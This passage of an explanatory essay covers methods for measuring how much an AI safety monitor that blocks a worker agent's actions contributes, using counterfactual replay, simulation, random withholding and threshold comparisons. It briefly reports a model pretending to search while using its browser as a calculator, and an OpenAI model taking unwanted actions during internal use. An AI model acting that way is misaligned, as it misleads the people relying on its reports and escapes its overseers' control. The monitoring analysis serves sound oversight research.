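With b = 0.7 and a = 0.6, the bounds are 0.1/0.7 = 14% and 0.4/0.7 = 57%. Tian and Pearl show that no one can narrow them without further assumptions. The formula also requires a fair comparison, such as one that assigns the monitor to runs at random. If operators switched it on mainly for difficult tasks, the difference between the logged success rates would partly reflect task difficulty.

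Courts have often held a defendant responsible when an exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease. Tian and Pearl point out that this is a conservative reading of "more probable than not", because the lower bound on the probability of necessity is 1 − a/b, which exceeds one half whenever b is more than twice a. Neither refund worker's success rate doubles. The current worker's rises by a factor of 1.17. The older worker's rises from 30% to 50%, a factor of 1.67, so the probability of necessity is between 40% and 100%.

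If we assume monotonicity, which here means that the monitor never turns a success into a failure, the probability of necessity equals its lower bound, 14%. This assumption gives the monitor the least credit for each success because a monitor that spoils nothing needs only 10 recoveries to produce the net gain of 10. No experiment can confirm the assumption, because it concerns pairs of results that nobody can observe together. It also looks doubtful for monitors like the critic of Vasudev and colleagues, which interrupted a worker that already had the right answer.

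### What the log adds

The log of Tuesday's run can narrow the range considerably. If the monitor approved every action and the worker sees no trace of approvals, the same run would have succeeded without the monitor.

In the earlier example, the monitor stepped in on 40 of the 100 tasks. Suppose 25 of those 40 runs succeeded. Since the whole gain of 10 comes from these runs, 15 of the 40 would have succeeded without the monitor and the other 25 would have failed. The number of recoveries is therefore between 10 and 25. For a successful run in which the monitor stepped in, the probability of necessity is between 40% and 100%, and for any other successful run it is zero.

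Branching from the point where the monitor stepped in can narrow the range further, because the same formula applies to the success rates from that state. If the monitor's replacement e-mail always leads to success and the worker's own e-mail does so one time in five, both bounds are 80%. The bounds are equal whenever one of the two actions has a certain result, and they are uninformative, at 0% and 100%, when both actions succeed half the time. But a handful of continuations can't establish that a result is certain. An action with a true success rate of 55% would still succeed in five out of five continuations about 5% of the time.

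Partial knowledge of a system's causal structure can also tighten Tian and Pearl's bounds, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) gives a method for doing this.

### Rerunning with the same draws

Replacing the remaining range with a single figure requires a model of how chance enters the run. With that model, one can infer the random draws behind the recorded run, remove the monitor, and run again with the same draws. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, explain why this model is hard to choose. The probabilities below come from their example, with refund actions added.

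| The worker's next action | With the monitor's message | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the customer | 25% | 0% |
| Reopen the policy | 25% | 25% |
| Check earlier refunds | 30% | 25% |
| Pay | 20% | 50% |

In the recorded run, the worker had the monitor's message and reopened the policy. If the program that picks the action divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, in the order of the table, and draws a number, that number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5. Without the message, the same number would have selected "check earlier refunds", or "pay" if the program listed "pay" first of the two. The order of the list doesn't affect any action's probability, so no experiment on the worker's behaviour could reveal it, but it determines whether the worker would have paid at once without the message.

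The first of these answers is also implausible. Without the message, the worker is less likely to check earlier refunds and just as likely to reopen the policy, so the message gave it no reason to prefer reopening the policy over checking earlier refunds. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability, which rules out such switches. Under this condition, another option can replace the recorded one only if its probability has changed by a larger factor than the recorded option's. Here the factors are 1 for reopening the policy, 0.83 for checking earlier refunds and 2.5 for paying, so the worker could switch only to paying.

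Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. For each option j with probability pⱼ, it draws a number gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ), where uⱼ is uniform between 0 and 1, and selects the option with the largest value of log pⱼ + gⱼ. This reproduces the original probabilities exactly. For a monitored run, the procedure would be:

1. For every recorded choice, sample values of g under which the recorded option wins. The simplest way is to draw values repeatedly and discard those that would have led to another choice.
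2. Set the monitor to "always allow". This changes what the worker reads, and therefore its probabilities.
3. Add the sampled values of g to the logarithms of the new probabilities, select the largest, and continue in this way to the end of the run.
4. Repeat with newly sampled values. If the recorded run succeeded, the share of failures estimates the probability of necessity.

In the example, the worker still reopens the policy in 77% of the samples and pays in the other 23%.

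Oberst and Sontag prove that stability implies monotonicity when there are only two options. Their model would therefore give 14%, the lowest value the two rates allow, if it were applied directly to success and failure. Applying it to each of the worker's choices could give a higher value, because a small change early in a run can lead to new situations in which the worker makes different mistakes. The monitor can then still rescue some runs and spoil others.

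Stability doesn't rule out every odd result. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, give an example in which the Gumbel-max model raises the probability of an outcome from 60% to 65%. The outcome was possible in the recorded run but didn't occur, which should hardly make it more likely in the alternative. They add a condition to prevent this and compute bounds over all causal models that satisfy both stability and the new condition. In the example, the bounds meet at 60%, whereas without any conditions they run from 0% to 100%. Over a long run, wide bounds at single steps add up and can leave almost nothing certain. The transition probabilities are usually estimates too, so *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also bounds the Gumbel-max answer over a set of possible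 values.

A more ordinary danger is an incorrect model of the environment. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, hid their glucose levels, and had a program learn a model of the disease and a treatment policy from the remaining data. The new policy was worse than the original treatment, but the model rated it as better. By the model's estimate, 10% of the patients died but would probably have lived under the new policy. The full record of one such patient showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. Oberst and Sontag present the method as a way to find cases for experts to review, which seems the right use for it. An environment that can be restored avoids this error because it computes the consequences of each action itself.

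### Reusing a language model's random choices

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible token, and a sampler picks one. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) sample with the Gumbel-max rule and store the state of the random number generator at every token. After someone edits the text, the model computes new probabilities, and the sampler reuses the original random draws. In their example, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. When "blue" is changed to "purple", ordinary generation continues by thanking the user for the question. With the original draws, the model keeps the sentence's structure and writes that purple is the colour of lavender.

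Restarting with the same seed would not achieve this, because the random stream would start from its first number, as it did in the restored snapshots of Pakhomov and Nijkamp. The method of Chatzi and colleagues needs no retraining and little memory, and they implemented it for two open models with 8 billion parameters each. If nobody stored the draws, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes how to infer plausible ones from the recorded text.

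For a monitored run, an experimenter would execute the refused action, delete the refusal from the worker's history, and generate the worker's later messages with the stored draws. Like exact replay, this is impossible with most hosted models. Many systems also restrict the sampler to the most likely tokens, and Chatzi and colleagues note that this removes the guarantee of counterfactual stability.

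Long runs raise a further problem because each stored draw belongs to a position in the text. If the worker's message without the refusal is five tokens shorter, every later draw applies to a different token. The experimenter could realign the draws at the start of each action, but the two runs may soon contain different numbers of actions, and any rule for matching those actions is another choice of coupling.

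Reusing the draws also biases the result towards the recorded text. According to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), it always makes the observed token more likely than it would otherwise be. Suppose the monitor's reason mentioned order 15 and the worker then refunded order 15. Without that reason, the worker might have chosen order 15 only 10% of the time, but the reused draws would produce it more often. The worker could then appear able to find the right order by itself, and the monitor would get too little credit.

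### When equivalent simulators disagree

Großmann, Mukherjee and Vollmer (2024), in *Peculiarities of Counterfactual Point Process Generation*, show how much the choice of coupling can matter outside language models. They study sequences of events, such as traffic accidents, whose rate can change over time. Three standard simulation methods generate sequences with exactly the same probabilities:

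- The naïve method divides time into tiny intervals and draws a random number in each to decide whether an event occurs.
- The integration method draws a random amount for each event and waits until the accumulated rate reaches that amount.
- The thinning method generates too many candidate events and randomly rejects some of them.

The researchers then take one observed sequence and ask how it would have looked at a different rate. Under the naïve method, some events disappear or new ones appear, while the others keep their times. Under the integration method, every event still happens, but earlier or later. Under thinning, candidate events can switch between accepted and rejected. Thinning uses an upper limit on the rate, and changing that limit changes how the observed sequence would have looked, even though it doesn't affect the probabilities of the sequences.

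Großmann and colleagues choose between such methods by looking at the physical process. In their simulated epidemic, a slightly less infectious virus spreads along the same chains of infection but more slowly, which resembles the integration method. Adding contacts between people opens new chains, which is closer to the naïve method. The right coupling can therefore depend on which change is being considered.

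For a language model, the physical process is the sampler, and an operator can know exactly how it works, whereas a doctor can only guess how chance entered a patient's illness. But a second operator could run the same worker and monitor with a sampler that uses intervals, get the same success rates of 60% and 70%, and reach a different verdict on an identical log. I see little reason to give the monitor more credit under one sampler than under the other. I would therefore report the bounds first and treat any single figure as conditional on the coupling that produced it.

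### A clinician who can override an AI

In their paper on counterfactual effect decomposition, Triantafyllou and colleagues ask how a different action would have changed the outcome of a recorded run, and how much of that change would have come from the agents' later responses. They use the sepsis setting mentioned earlier, where a clinician can override an AI much as a monitor can override a worker. The AI recommends one of eight treatments in each round, and treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

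In one failed run, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. The researchers estimate that treatment would have succeeded with a probability of 82% if the clinician had overridden it with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. To divide this effect, they compare three versions of the run:

| Version | Treatment at step 10 | Later decisions by the AI and the clinician | Probability of success |
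|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Ventilation | As recorded | 0 |
| Mixed | Ventilation | As they would be after vasopressors | 0.374 |
| Counterfactual | Vasopressors | As they would be after vasopressors | 0.82 |

The difference between the first two rows, 0.374, is the effect through the agents. The difference between the last two, 0.446, is the effect through the patient's condition. The two differences add up to the whole effect because the middle value cancels out.

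A more obvious way to measure the environment's part would be to change the treatment and keep all later decisions as recorded. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that this measure and the effect through the agents do not generally add up to the total effect, so they change the agents' decisions first and the treatment second. This order assigns any interaction between the two changes entirely to the environment, though they don't discuss it in these terms. Putting the worker first similarly affects the division between worker and monitor.

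The researchers then divide the agents' part with Shapley values. The value of a set of agents is the change in the outcome when only those agents respond to the new treatment and the others repeat their recorded decisions. In the example, the AI's responses account for 26.5% of the total effect and the clinician's for 19.1%. The remaining 54.4% goes through the patient's condition. The researchers suggest using these figures to assign blame. If the clinician can't be expected to predict how the AI will respond, they say the clinician should bear 73.5% of the blame for accepting the recommendation.

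They divide the environment's part differently, according to how much knowing the chance events at each step would reduce uncertainty about it. In the example, knowing the patient's counterfactual state at step 13 would remove almost all of the uncertainty. Across 437 alternative actions, a few states usually accounted for most of this part. Someone reconstructing a run could therefore concentrate on a few moments.

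For the main experiment, the researchers generated 600 failed runs and tried every possible alternative action. They kept the 8,728 actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. The sum of the separate effects through the AI and the clinician differed from their joint effect by up to 95%. The clinician's share of the effect fell as their trust in the AI rose, reaching zero when they accepted everything.

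A second experiment shows a limitation for monitors that only give advice. A language model tells two simulated workers which objects to collect in a grid and where to deliver them. When the researchers forced one worker to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the language model sent that worker to a different destination. The language model still received a share of zero, because its instructions affect the grid only through the worker's movements, and the calculation credits those movements to the worker. By the same logic, a monitor that only warns would get nothing, even if the worker would never have changed course without the warning. A monitor that replaces actions can get a share because it affects the environment directly.

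The results also depend on the coupling. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the chance terms are independent and that each variable's possible values have an order in which a larger random number never selects an earlier value. This is the interval mechanism from the refund example above, where the order of the list determined the answer. They repeated the sepsis experiment with five other random orderings and reached similar conclusions. This suggests that the averages over thousands of actions are stable, but it doesn't show that the 82% or its division would stay the same in a particular run. All five alternatives also use intervals, so the check doesn't cover the Gumbel-max model or independent draws.

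The experiments change one action in a failed run and leave both agents in place. To answer the manager's question about Tuesday, an investigator would start from a successful run and replace all the monitor's verdicts with approvals. The same division would then separate the direct effect of the blocked actions from the effect of the worker's later responses.

### Blocks that turn out to be unnecessary

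Even when every chance event in a run is known, it is sometimes unclear whether the monitor deserves credit for the outcome. Suppose the monitor blocks a refund to the wrong customer. Without the block, the worker would have checked the list of payments, noticed the mistake and reversed the refund a minute later. Under the but-for test, which lawyers use in such cases, the monitor gets credit only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The monitor fails this test if the outcome is defined as "the task succeeded", because the worker would have corrected the error, but passes if it is defined as "no money ever went to the wrong customer".

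The result also depends on whether the cause is described as this one block or as the monitor as a whole. Without this block, the monitor might have caught the mistake at the next checkpoint. In that case the outcome didn't depend on the block, though it may still have depended on having a monitor.

Philosophers call it pre-emption when one cause acts first and prevents a backup from acting. In overdetermination, two sufficient causes act together. For example, the monitor and the payment system's check might both reject the same refund. Under the but-for test, neither gets credit, although the refund would have gone through if both had been missing.

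Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of an actual cause for such cases. In the version in Halpern's book *Actual Causality* (2016), an event is a cause of an outcome if both occurred and the outcome depends on the event when certain other facts are held as they actually were. The cause must also have no unnecessary parts. In the pre-emption case, the worker never reversed a refund, because there was none to reverse. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the block, the money stays with the wrong customer and the task fails, so the block is a cause of the success. In the overdetermined case, the two rejections together are the cause, and each is part of it.

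Whether the block counts as a cause under this definition also depends on which events the causal model includes. If the model includes only the block and the final result, there is no reversal to hold fixed, and the block no longer counts as a cause.

If the environment can be restored, an operator can run a simple version of this test without calling either model. The operator executes the refused action, then replays the worker's recorded later actions and checks the final state. In the run where the worker reopened the policy after the refusal and paid the correct refund, this would produce two refunds, one wrong and one correct. The final check would fail, so the block counts as a cause of the success.

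The test tends to give the monitor too much credit, because the recorded actions can't include the worker's correction of a mistake that never took effect. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, finds a similar problem when estimating how one training example affects a model: replaying a fixed log can give an effect with the opposite sign from the one that occurs when later data can change. An operator can use the recorded actions to find out what stopped the wrong refund, but needs to let the worker respond to find out whether it would have corrected the mistake.

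## Systems and actions that cannot be rerun

An operator can execute a refused refund in a simulated shop and watch how the worker responds. Running the same experiment in a real shop would pay a real customer, and the operator couldn't fully undo the effect on that customer. The operator also has no record of what the refund would have caused, because the monitor blocked it. The operator has to estimate those consequences from a simulation or from similar actions that the monitor happened to allow.

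### What an irreversible action takes away

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever restores it must be able to write it back without another person's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A private file can meet all three requirements, but an e-mail fails the third as soon as it arrives, even if the sender deletes the stored copy.

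Payments are less clear, because the operator may be able to claim the money back. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible only if no compensation exists or if compensating would cost too much. That definition is sensible for deciding what an agent may do alone but too lenient for an experiment. A customer who receives a wrong refund and then loses it may complain or stop trusting the shop's e-mails, so a run that continues from there differs from one in which the refund never went out.

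*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and says that undoing external effects such as payments is rarer still.

Restoring a live system can also destroy other people's work. In one experiment by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file, a second writer edited it afterwards, and the researchers restored the version from before the agent's edit. The second writer's changes disappeared in all eight cases. Experimenters should therefore restore a copy instead of the live system.

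It is often hard to tell from an action's name whether the action can be undone. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab and reopened it, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in their Chromium and Firefox setups but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. They also labelled 536 agent tools by how reversible their effects are and classed 115 as irreversible. One of the two researchers later reviewed 148 of the labels with AI suggestions and agreed with only 75, mostly because he thought the effects were harder to undo than the label said.

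### Replaying up to the first irreversible act

Suppose the refund worker reads policies and orders for 29 steps, then tries to pay the wrong customer at step 30. Nothing before step 30 has affected anyone outside, so an experimenter can rebuild the state just before the payment in a copy of the database and check it against the log. The experimenter can then test any monitor on the pending payment in its true context. But if the payment goes through, the next observations come from a payment provider and perhaps from the customer, so the experimenter has to simulate both.

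The best time to save a copy is when the monitor refuses an action, because the action has not yet changed the outside world. If an operator saves a copy at every refusal, they can later execute the refused actions in those copies, using stand-ins for the payment provider and the mail server.

The simplest stand-in for a system that cannot be rerun returns its recorded results. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a mock replay, which gives a new model the recorded tool results, from a live replay, which runs against current systems. Neither can show what a blocked payment would have done. A mock replay has no result for a call that the original run never completed, and a live replay runs after conditions have changed, when the customer may already have the correct refund.

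A stand-in can also generate its results. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes tests of customer-service agents in which tools with side effects return synthetic responses in the right format. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. But they do not cover persistent state or side effects, which matter a great deal for a monitor that prevents double payments.

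Researchers at OpenAI built a more elaborate simulator to predict how a new model would behave in use (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). Letting the new model act on live systems could have caused the harm they wanted to predict, so a language model simulates the tools' responses. The simulating model has access to the original run, a copy of the code as it was during that run, in which it can execute commands, and records of how tools responded in other runs. It also has read-only access to network services.

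The simulator was tested on data from about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI employees. A judging model was given a real ending and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator ran without the extra aids, and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

The simulated responses look real to the judge model, but this doesn't show that they are correct. A payment provider might plausibly accept or reject a refund, and the monitor's measured effect depends on which would have happened. The simulator and the judge were also both based on GPT-5.4, so they may share blind spots.

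A stronger test is to simulate the unchanged system and compare the results with what really happened. Williams and colleagues did this too, and for the Codex runs the simulated rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones. In their larger study of ChatGPT conversations, some forecasts were very inaccurate. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real environment. Researchers should therefore simulate the monitored system as it is before they simulate the monitor's removal, because they can check the first simulation against the log.

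People are harder to simulate than tools. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 real users and found that the simulators made the tasks easier.

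A 9-point difference is almost as large as the 10-point removal effect in the refund example. Part of the error cancels when the same simulated customer appears in both versions of a run, unless the customer's reaction determines how much the monitor matters. Suppose simulated customers report every wrong refund, while real ones often keep the money. The simulated worker can then correct its mistakes without a monitor, so the monitor looks less useful than it is. Operators can sometimes avoid this problem by measuring an earlier outcome. For example, a copy of the database is enough to check whether the right amount went to the right account, but not whether the customer was satisfied.

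### Human takeovers in Waymo's cars

A study by the self-driving car company Waymo shows what simulated continuation can look like on a large scale. The overseer was a human driver, not an AI model. A trained operator sat behind the wheel, watched the car drive itself and could take over at any moment. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, covered 6.1 million miles driven this way around Phoenix in 2019, and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. For each takeover, they estimated what would have happened without it:

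1. They gave the driving software the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data from the moment of the takeover, and let it drive on in simulation for a few seconds. They used the same software version as in the car.
2. They checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded path of another road user.
3. If it did, they replaced that path with the output of a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
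4. They checked again for contact and estimated how severe it would be.

The third step is necessary because the other drivers were reacting to the operator's driving. Suppose the car starts to brake for a pedestrian on the pavement, but the operator sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and drives on. The driver behind never has to slow down. In a simulation without the takeover, the car keeps braking, and the recorded car behind drives into it unless the simulation lets the driver behind react.

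The study reports 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. The later claim that the human prevented 62% of crashes comes from dividing 29 by 47. But two of the 29 were real collisions that happened after a takeover. The researchers counted them as simulated because the simulation predicted a somewhat worse collision without the takeover. The operators therefore prevented 27 of the 47 contacts outright, or 57%. One of the 18 actual contacts involved a car with no operator, and leaving it out gives 27 of 46, or 59%.

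The study's crash count includes every contact, even those where a pedestrian or cyclist bumped into a stationary car. Of the 29 simulated contacts, 16 were in the lowest severity class, where no injury is expected, and five would probably have set off an airbag.

The result is more informative when expressed as a removal effect. With operators, there were 19 contacts in 6.1 million miles, or 3.1 per million. The simulation implies that there would have been 46 without them, or 7.5 per million. The operators therefore prevented about 4.4 contacts per million miles. The 47 events leave out all the miles that the software drove without trouble, so the 62% is not the human's share of the credit for safe driving.

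All of these figures depend on how the simulated road users behave. The model gives one fixed response to each situation, although real drivers differ and are sometimes distracted. In one case, a car was coming the wrong way down the road late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped in its lane and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The simulated collision happened only because the researchers assumed, reasonably, that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve.

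The simulation could also have missed collisions. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, so there must have been more than 29,000 takeovers. If the simulation wrongly cleared one in every thousand takeovers, at least 29 contacts are missing, and the operators prevented at least 56 of 76, or 74%. If instead ten of the 27 simulated contacts were false, the operators prevented 17 of 37, or 46%. An error rate of one in a thousand may be too pessimistic, since very few takeovers had anything to do with safety. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations can't establish what would have happened, and suggest giving each outcome a probability.

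The 62% figure also depends on the assumption that no takeover caused a contact. The published counts don't show whether the software would have avoided any of the real collisions if the operator had not taken over.

The figure also does not apply to newer cars. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an American road-safety institute, reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. The study compares the cars with ordinary drivers, not with supervised cars, so it does not measure a new removal effect. But if the software now makes fewer mistakes, an operator has fewer to prevent.

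Waymo's method works well because a few seconds of simulation are usually enough to show whether two cars collide. A refund agent may need another dozen steps, and the customer may reply days later, so simulation errors have much longer to build up.

### OpenAI's replay with new safeguards

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports a replay of real internal work. A model designed to work alone for long periods had taken unwanted actions during limited internal use, so OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. To test this monitor, OpenAI reconstructed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity.

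This is encouraging evidence that the safeguards respond to the kinds of failure that prompted them. But OpenAI gives no counts, so one can't tell how large the improvement was or how much of it could be chance. OpenAI used only a few environments and chose them because something had gone wrong there. Environments chosen this way usually look better on a second run even if nothing has changed, as the placebo continuations of Canale and Soulis showed. OpenAI also notes that the model did not necessarily attempt the same action again, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction.

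The test also can't separate the monitor's contribution from the model's. OpenAI had meanwhile trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and doesn't say which version it used in the replay. If it used the new version, both the model and the monitor had changed. The test provides little evidence about false alarms, because every environment came from a past failure and a monitor that paused every run would have caught every failure.

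A more informative version would run each of the four combinations of old or new model with old or new safeguards several times, and would include ordinary tasks in which nothing had gone wrong. A Shapley calculation requires all four combinations, with the old versions as the references.

### Running the monitor silently

Some designs avoid both replay and simulation. An operator who doesn't yet depend on a monitor can record its verdict on every action without acting on those verdicts. The log then contains a verdict and a real outcome for each action.

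In a silent trial, the monitor flags actions but doesn't block them. The operator can see what happens when flagged actions go ahead, and so can count the harmful actions the monitor caught, but can't tell how many bad outcomes blocking would have prevented. A deployed system's log has the opposite gap, because it records what happened after a block but not what the blocked action would have done.

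Waghmare and Sufi similarly used recordings of 2,158 past runs of one model to test a rule that requests approval for risky actions. The rule would have requested approval for all 29 attack-related actions they could identify, while a simpler rule that treats reading as safe and writing as risky would have requested it for 18. In runs without an attack, the two rules would have made almost the same number of requests (1,904 and 1,895). The researchers rightly don't claim that the rule would have prevented harm, since nobody knows how users would have answered the requests.

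A silent trial lets every harmful action through, so it suits low-stakes tasks or systems that already have another safeguard. But if that safeguard is a monitor that blocks actions, the blocked actions have no outcomes to compare with the new monitor's verdicts. "Silent" doesn't always mean that alerts are withheld. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a system that runs "silently in the background" as it checks the work of clinicians in Nairobi, but still shows them its alerts.

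### Withholding the monitor at random

Once a monitor is in use, the operator can ignore a small, random fraction of its flags. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* recommends this for fraud detection at the payments company Stripe. A model that blocks suspicious payments changes the outcomes needed to evaluate it. Adding randomness in production lets the operator evaluate the model correctly and provides unbiased data for training the next one.

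The operator can release low-risk actions more often than high-risk ones, as long as the system records the probability each time. Suppose the monitor flags 700 refunds in a month:

| Risk score | Flagged | Chance of release | Released | Wrong among those released | Estimated wrong among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 500 | 20% | 100 | 30 | 150 |
| Above 0.8 | 200 | 2% | 4 | 3 | 150 |

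Each released refund in the first row stands for 5 flagged ones, and each in the second row stands for 50, so an estimated 300 of the 700 flagged refunds (43%) were wrong. Without the weights, the estimate would have been lower, at 33 of 104 (32%), because the riskiest refunds were the least likely to be released. But half of the weighted estimate comes from three refunds, so it is very uncertain.

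The same weights can estimate how a different rule would have performed. Let xᵢ be the situation in case i, vᵢ the verdict carried out and Yᵢ the outcome. If the logged system gave that verdict with probability μ and the new rule would give it with probability π, the estimated average outcome under the new rule is

(1/n) Σ Yᵢ · π(vᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(vᵢ | xᵢ).

For example, suppose the new rule blocks only refunds with scores above 0.8. A refund that scored 0.7 and was released gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. A blocked refund with the same score gets a weight of zero, since the new rule would never have blocked it.

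The method fails if the new rule would give a verdict that the logged system never gave. For example, if the monitor blocked every flagged action, the log has no cases to weight for a rule that would allow some of them, no matter how long the log is.

Reweighting past runs also becomes impractical when the new rule could change many verdicts in a run, because the probabilities of matching at each checkpoint multiply. With 17 checkpoints and a 90% chance of a matching verdict at each, only 17% of runs match the new rule at every checkpoint, and each of those gets a weight of 6. With a 50% chance, only about one run in 131,000 matches. Estimating the effect of replacing the worker is even harder, since the old worker may have had almost no chance of writing the new worker's exact commands.

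The operator can estimate the intervention advantage at one point in a run by randomizing whether to release the action there and leaving the monitor on for the rest of the run. To estimate the removal effect, the operator can switch the monitor off for whole runs chosen at random. If the worker keeps a memory between runs, the operator should randomize by customer or account so that memories from monitored runs don't affect unmonitored ones.

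The main objection to random withholding is that it deliberately allows harm. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, explain that exempting some users from moderation would leave up content that may hurt others, and that malicious users could exploit the randomness. An operator can exclude the most dangerous actions and cap the value of released refunds, but the experiment then provides no evidence about the excluded actions, and those actions may be the main reason for having a monitor.

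### Just above and just below the threshold

A monitor with a fixed threshold already treats very similar actions differently. If it blocks refunds that score above 0.6, it stops a refund at 0.601 and allows one at 0.599, although the two are probably about equally risky. A regression discontinuity design compares outcomes on either side of the threshold, and it doesn't require deliberately releasing dangerous actions.

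In practice, the threshold rarely decides everything. A person may stop a refund that scored 0.55, or an exemption may let one through at 0.65. One therefore divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in the probability of intervention:

effect = (Y₊ − Y₋) / (X₊ − X₋).

Y₊ and Y₋ are the average outcomes just above and just below the threshold, and X₊ and X₋ are the shares of cases on each side in which the monitor or someone else intervened. Suppose 64% of tasks succeed just above the threshold, where refunds are blocked in 85% of cases, and 58% succeed just below it, where refunds are blocked in 10% of cases. Blocking then raises the success rate by 6/0.75 = 8 percentage points.

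That effect is local to refunds with scores near 0.6 for which crossing the threshold decides whether a block happens. It doesn't measure what the monitor achieves at 0.95, so it can't replace the removal effect. It does help an operator decide whether to move the threshold slightly, a change that an operator with a restorable environment could test by replay.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used this design on Facebook, where a classifier monitored the people posting comments. A replay is impossible here because nobody can show the same people the same discussion again with a comment left in place. The classifier scores each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hides a comment from the default view if its score is above one threshold, and deletes it and warns its writer if the score is above a higher one. The data covered 412 million comments by American adults from June to August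 2022.

For each thread or user, the researchers took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold, and gave more weight to comments closer to it. They then counted how many comments followed, and how many of these Facebook hid or deleted. The table shows the estimated effect of deletion, with 95% intervals.

| Group | Later comments | Later comments hidden or deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Threads with up to 20 earlier comments | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) |
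| The same, without the original commenter | −7.4 (−13.4 to −1.4) | −0.88 (−1.53 to −0.22) |
| Threads with more than 20 | +43.2 (−83.0 to +169.4) | +2.3 (−3.0 to +7.6) |
| First-time offenders, next 7 days | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| First-time offenders, next 28 days | −2.0 (−10.1 to +6.1) | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) |

Deleting a comment in a short thread also led other people to break the rules less often. A count of correctly deleted comments would miss this effect, because it comes from how the people being overseen respond. In longer threads, the intervals are so wide that deletion might have had a large effect in either direction.

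Rule-breaking fell partly because there were fewer comments. Short threads just below the deletion threshold later received 27.7 comments on average, and Facebook acted on 1.5 of them, or 5.4%. Subtracting the estimated effects leaves 14.5 comments and 0.55 interventions, or 3.8%. The remaining comments therefore also seem to have broken the rules less often, although this calculation ignores the uncertainty in both effects. The outcome also depends on Facebook's moderation, so it misses any rule-breaking that nobody caught.

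The study can compare deleted comments only with hidden ones, because a comment just below the deletion threshold has already passed the threshold for hiding. Deletion might therefore have a larger effect when compared with doing nothing. Hiding had no significant effect in any group, but this again applies only to comments near the hiding threshold. The study also can't separate the effect of deletion from that of the warning that came with it.

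The design assumes that cases on either side of the threshold are otherwise alike. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested this by repeating the analysis on what happened before each comment, which the deletion can't have influenced, and found no significant differences. They also checked whether an unusual number of comments scored just below a threshold, which would suggest that people were adjusting their wording to stay under it, and found no sign of this.

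The second check is especially important for AI agents. A worker whose action is refused often tries again in a different way, and some of its later attempts will score just below the threshold because of the refusal. Analysts should therefore use only the first action in each run that scores near the threshold, as the Facebook study did with comments. They also need a monitor that returns the score, not just a verdict.

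Even then, the design would need about 1,030 runs on each side, all with scores close to 0.6, to have an 80% chance of detecting the jump from 58% to 64% in the refund example. Adjusting for how success changes with the score would require more runs.
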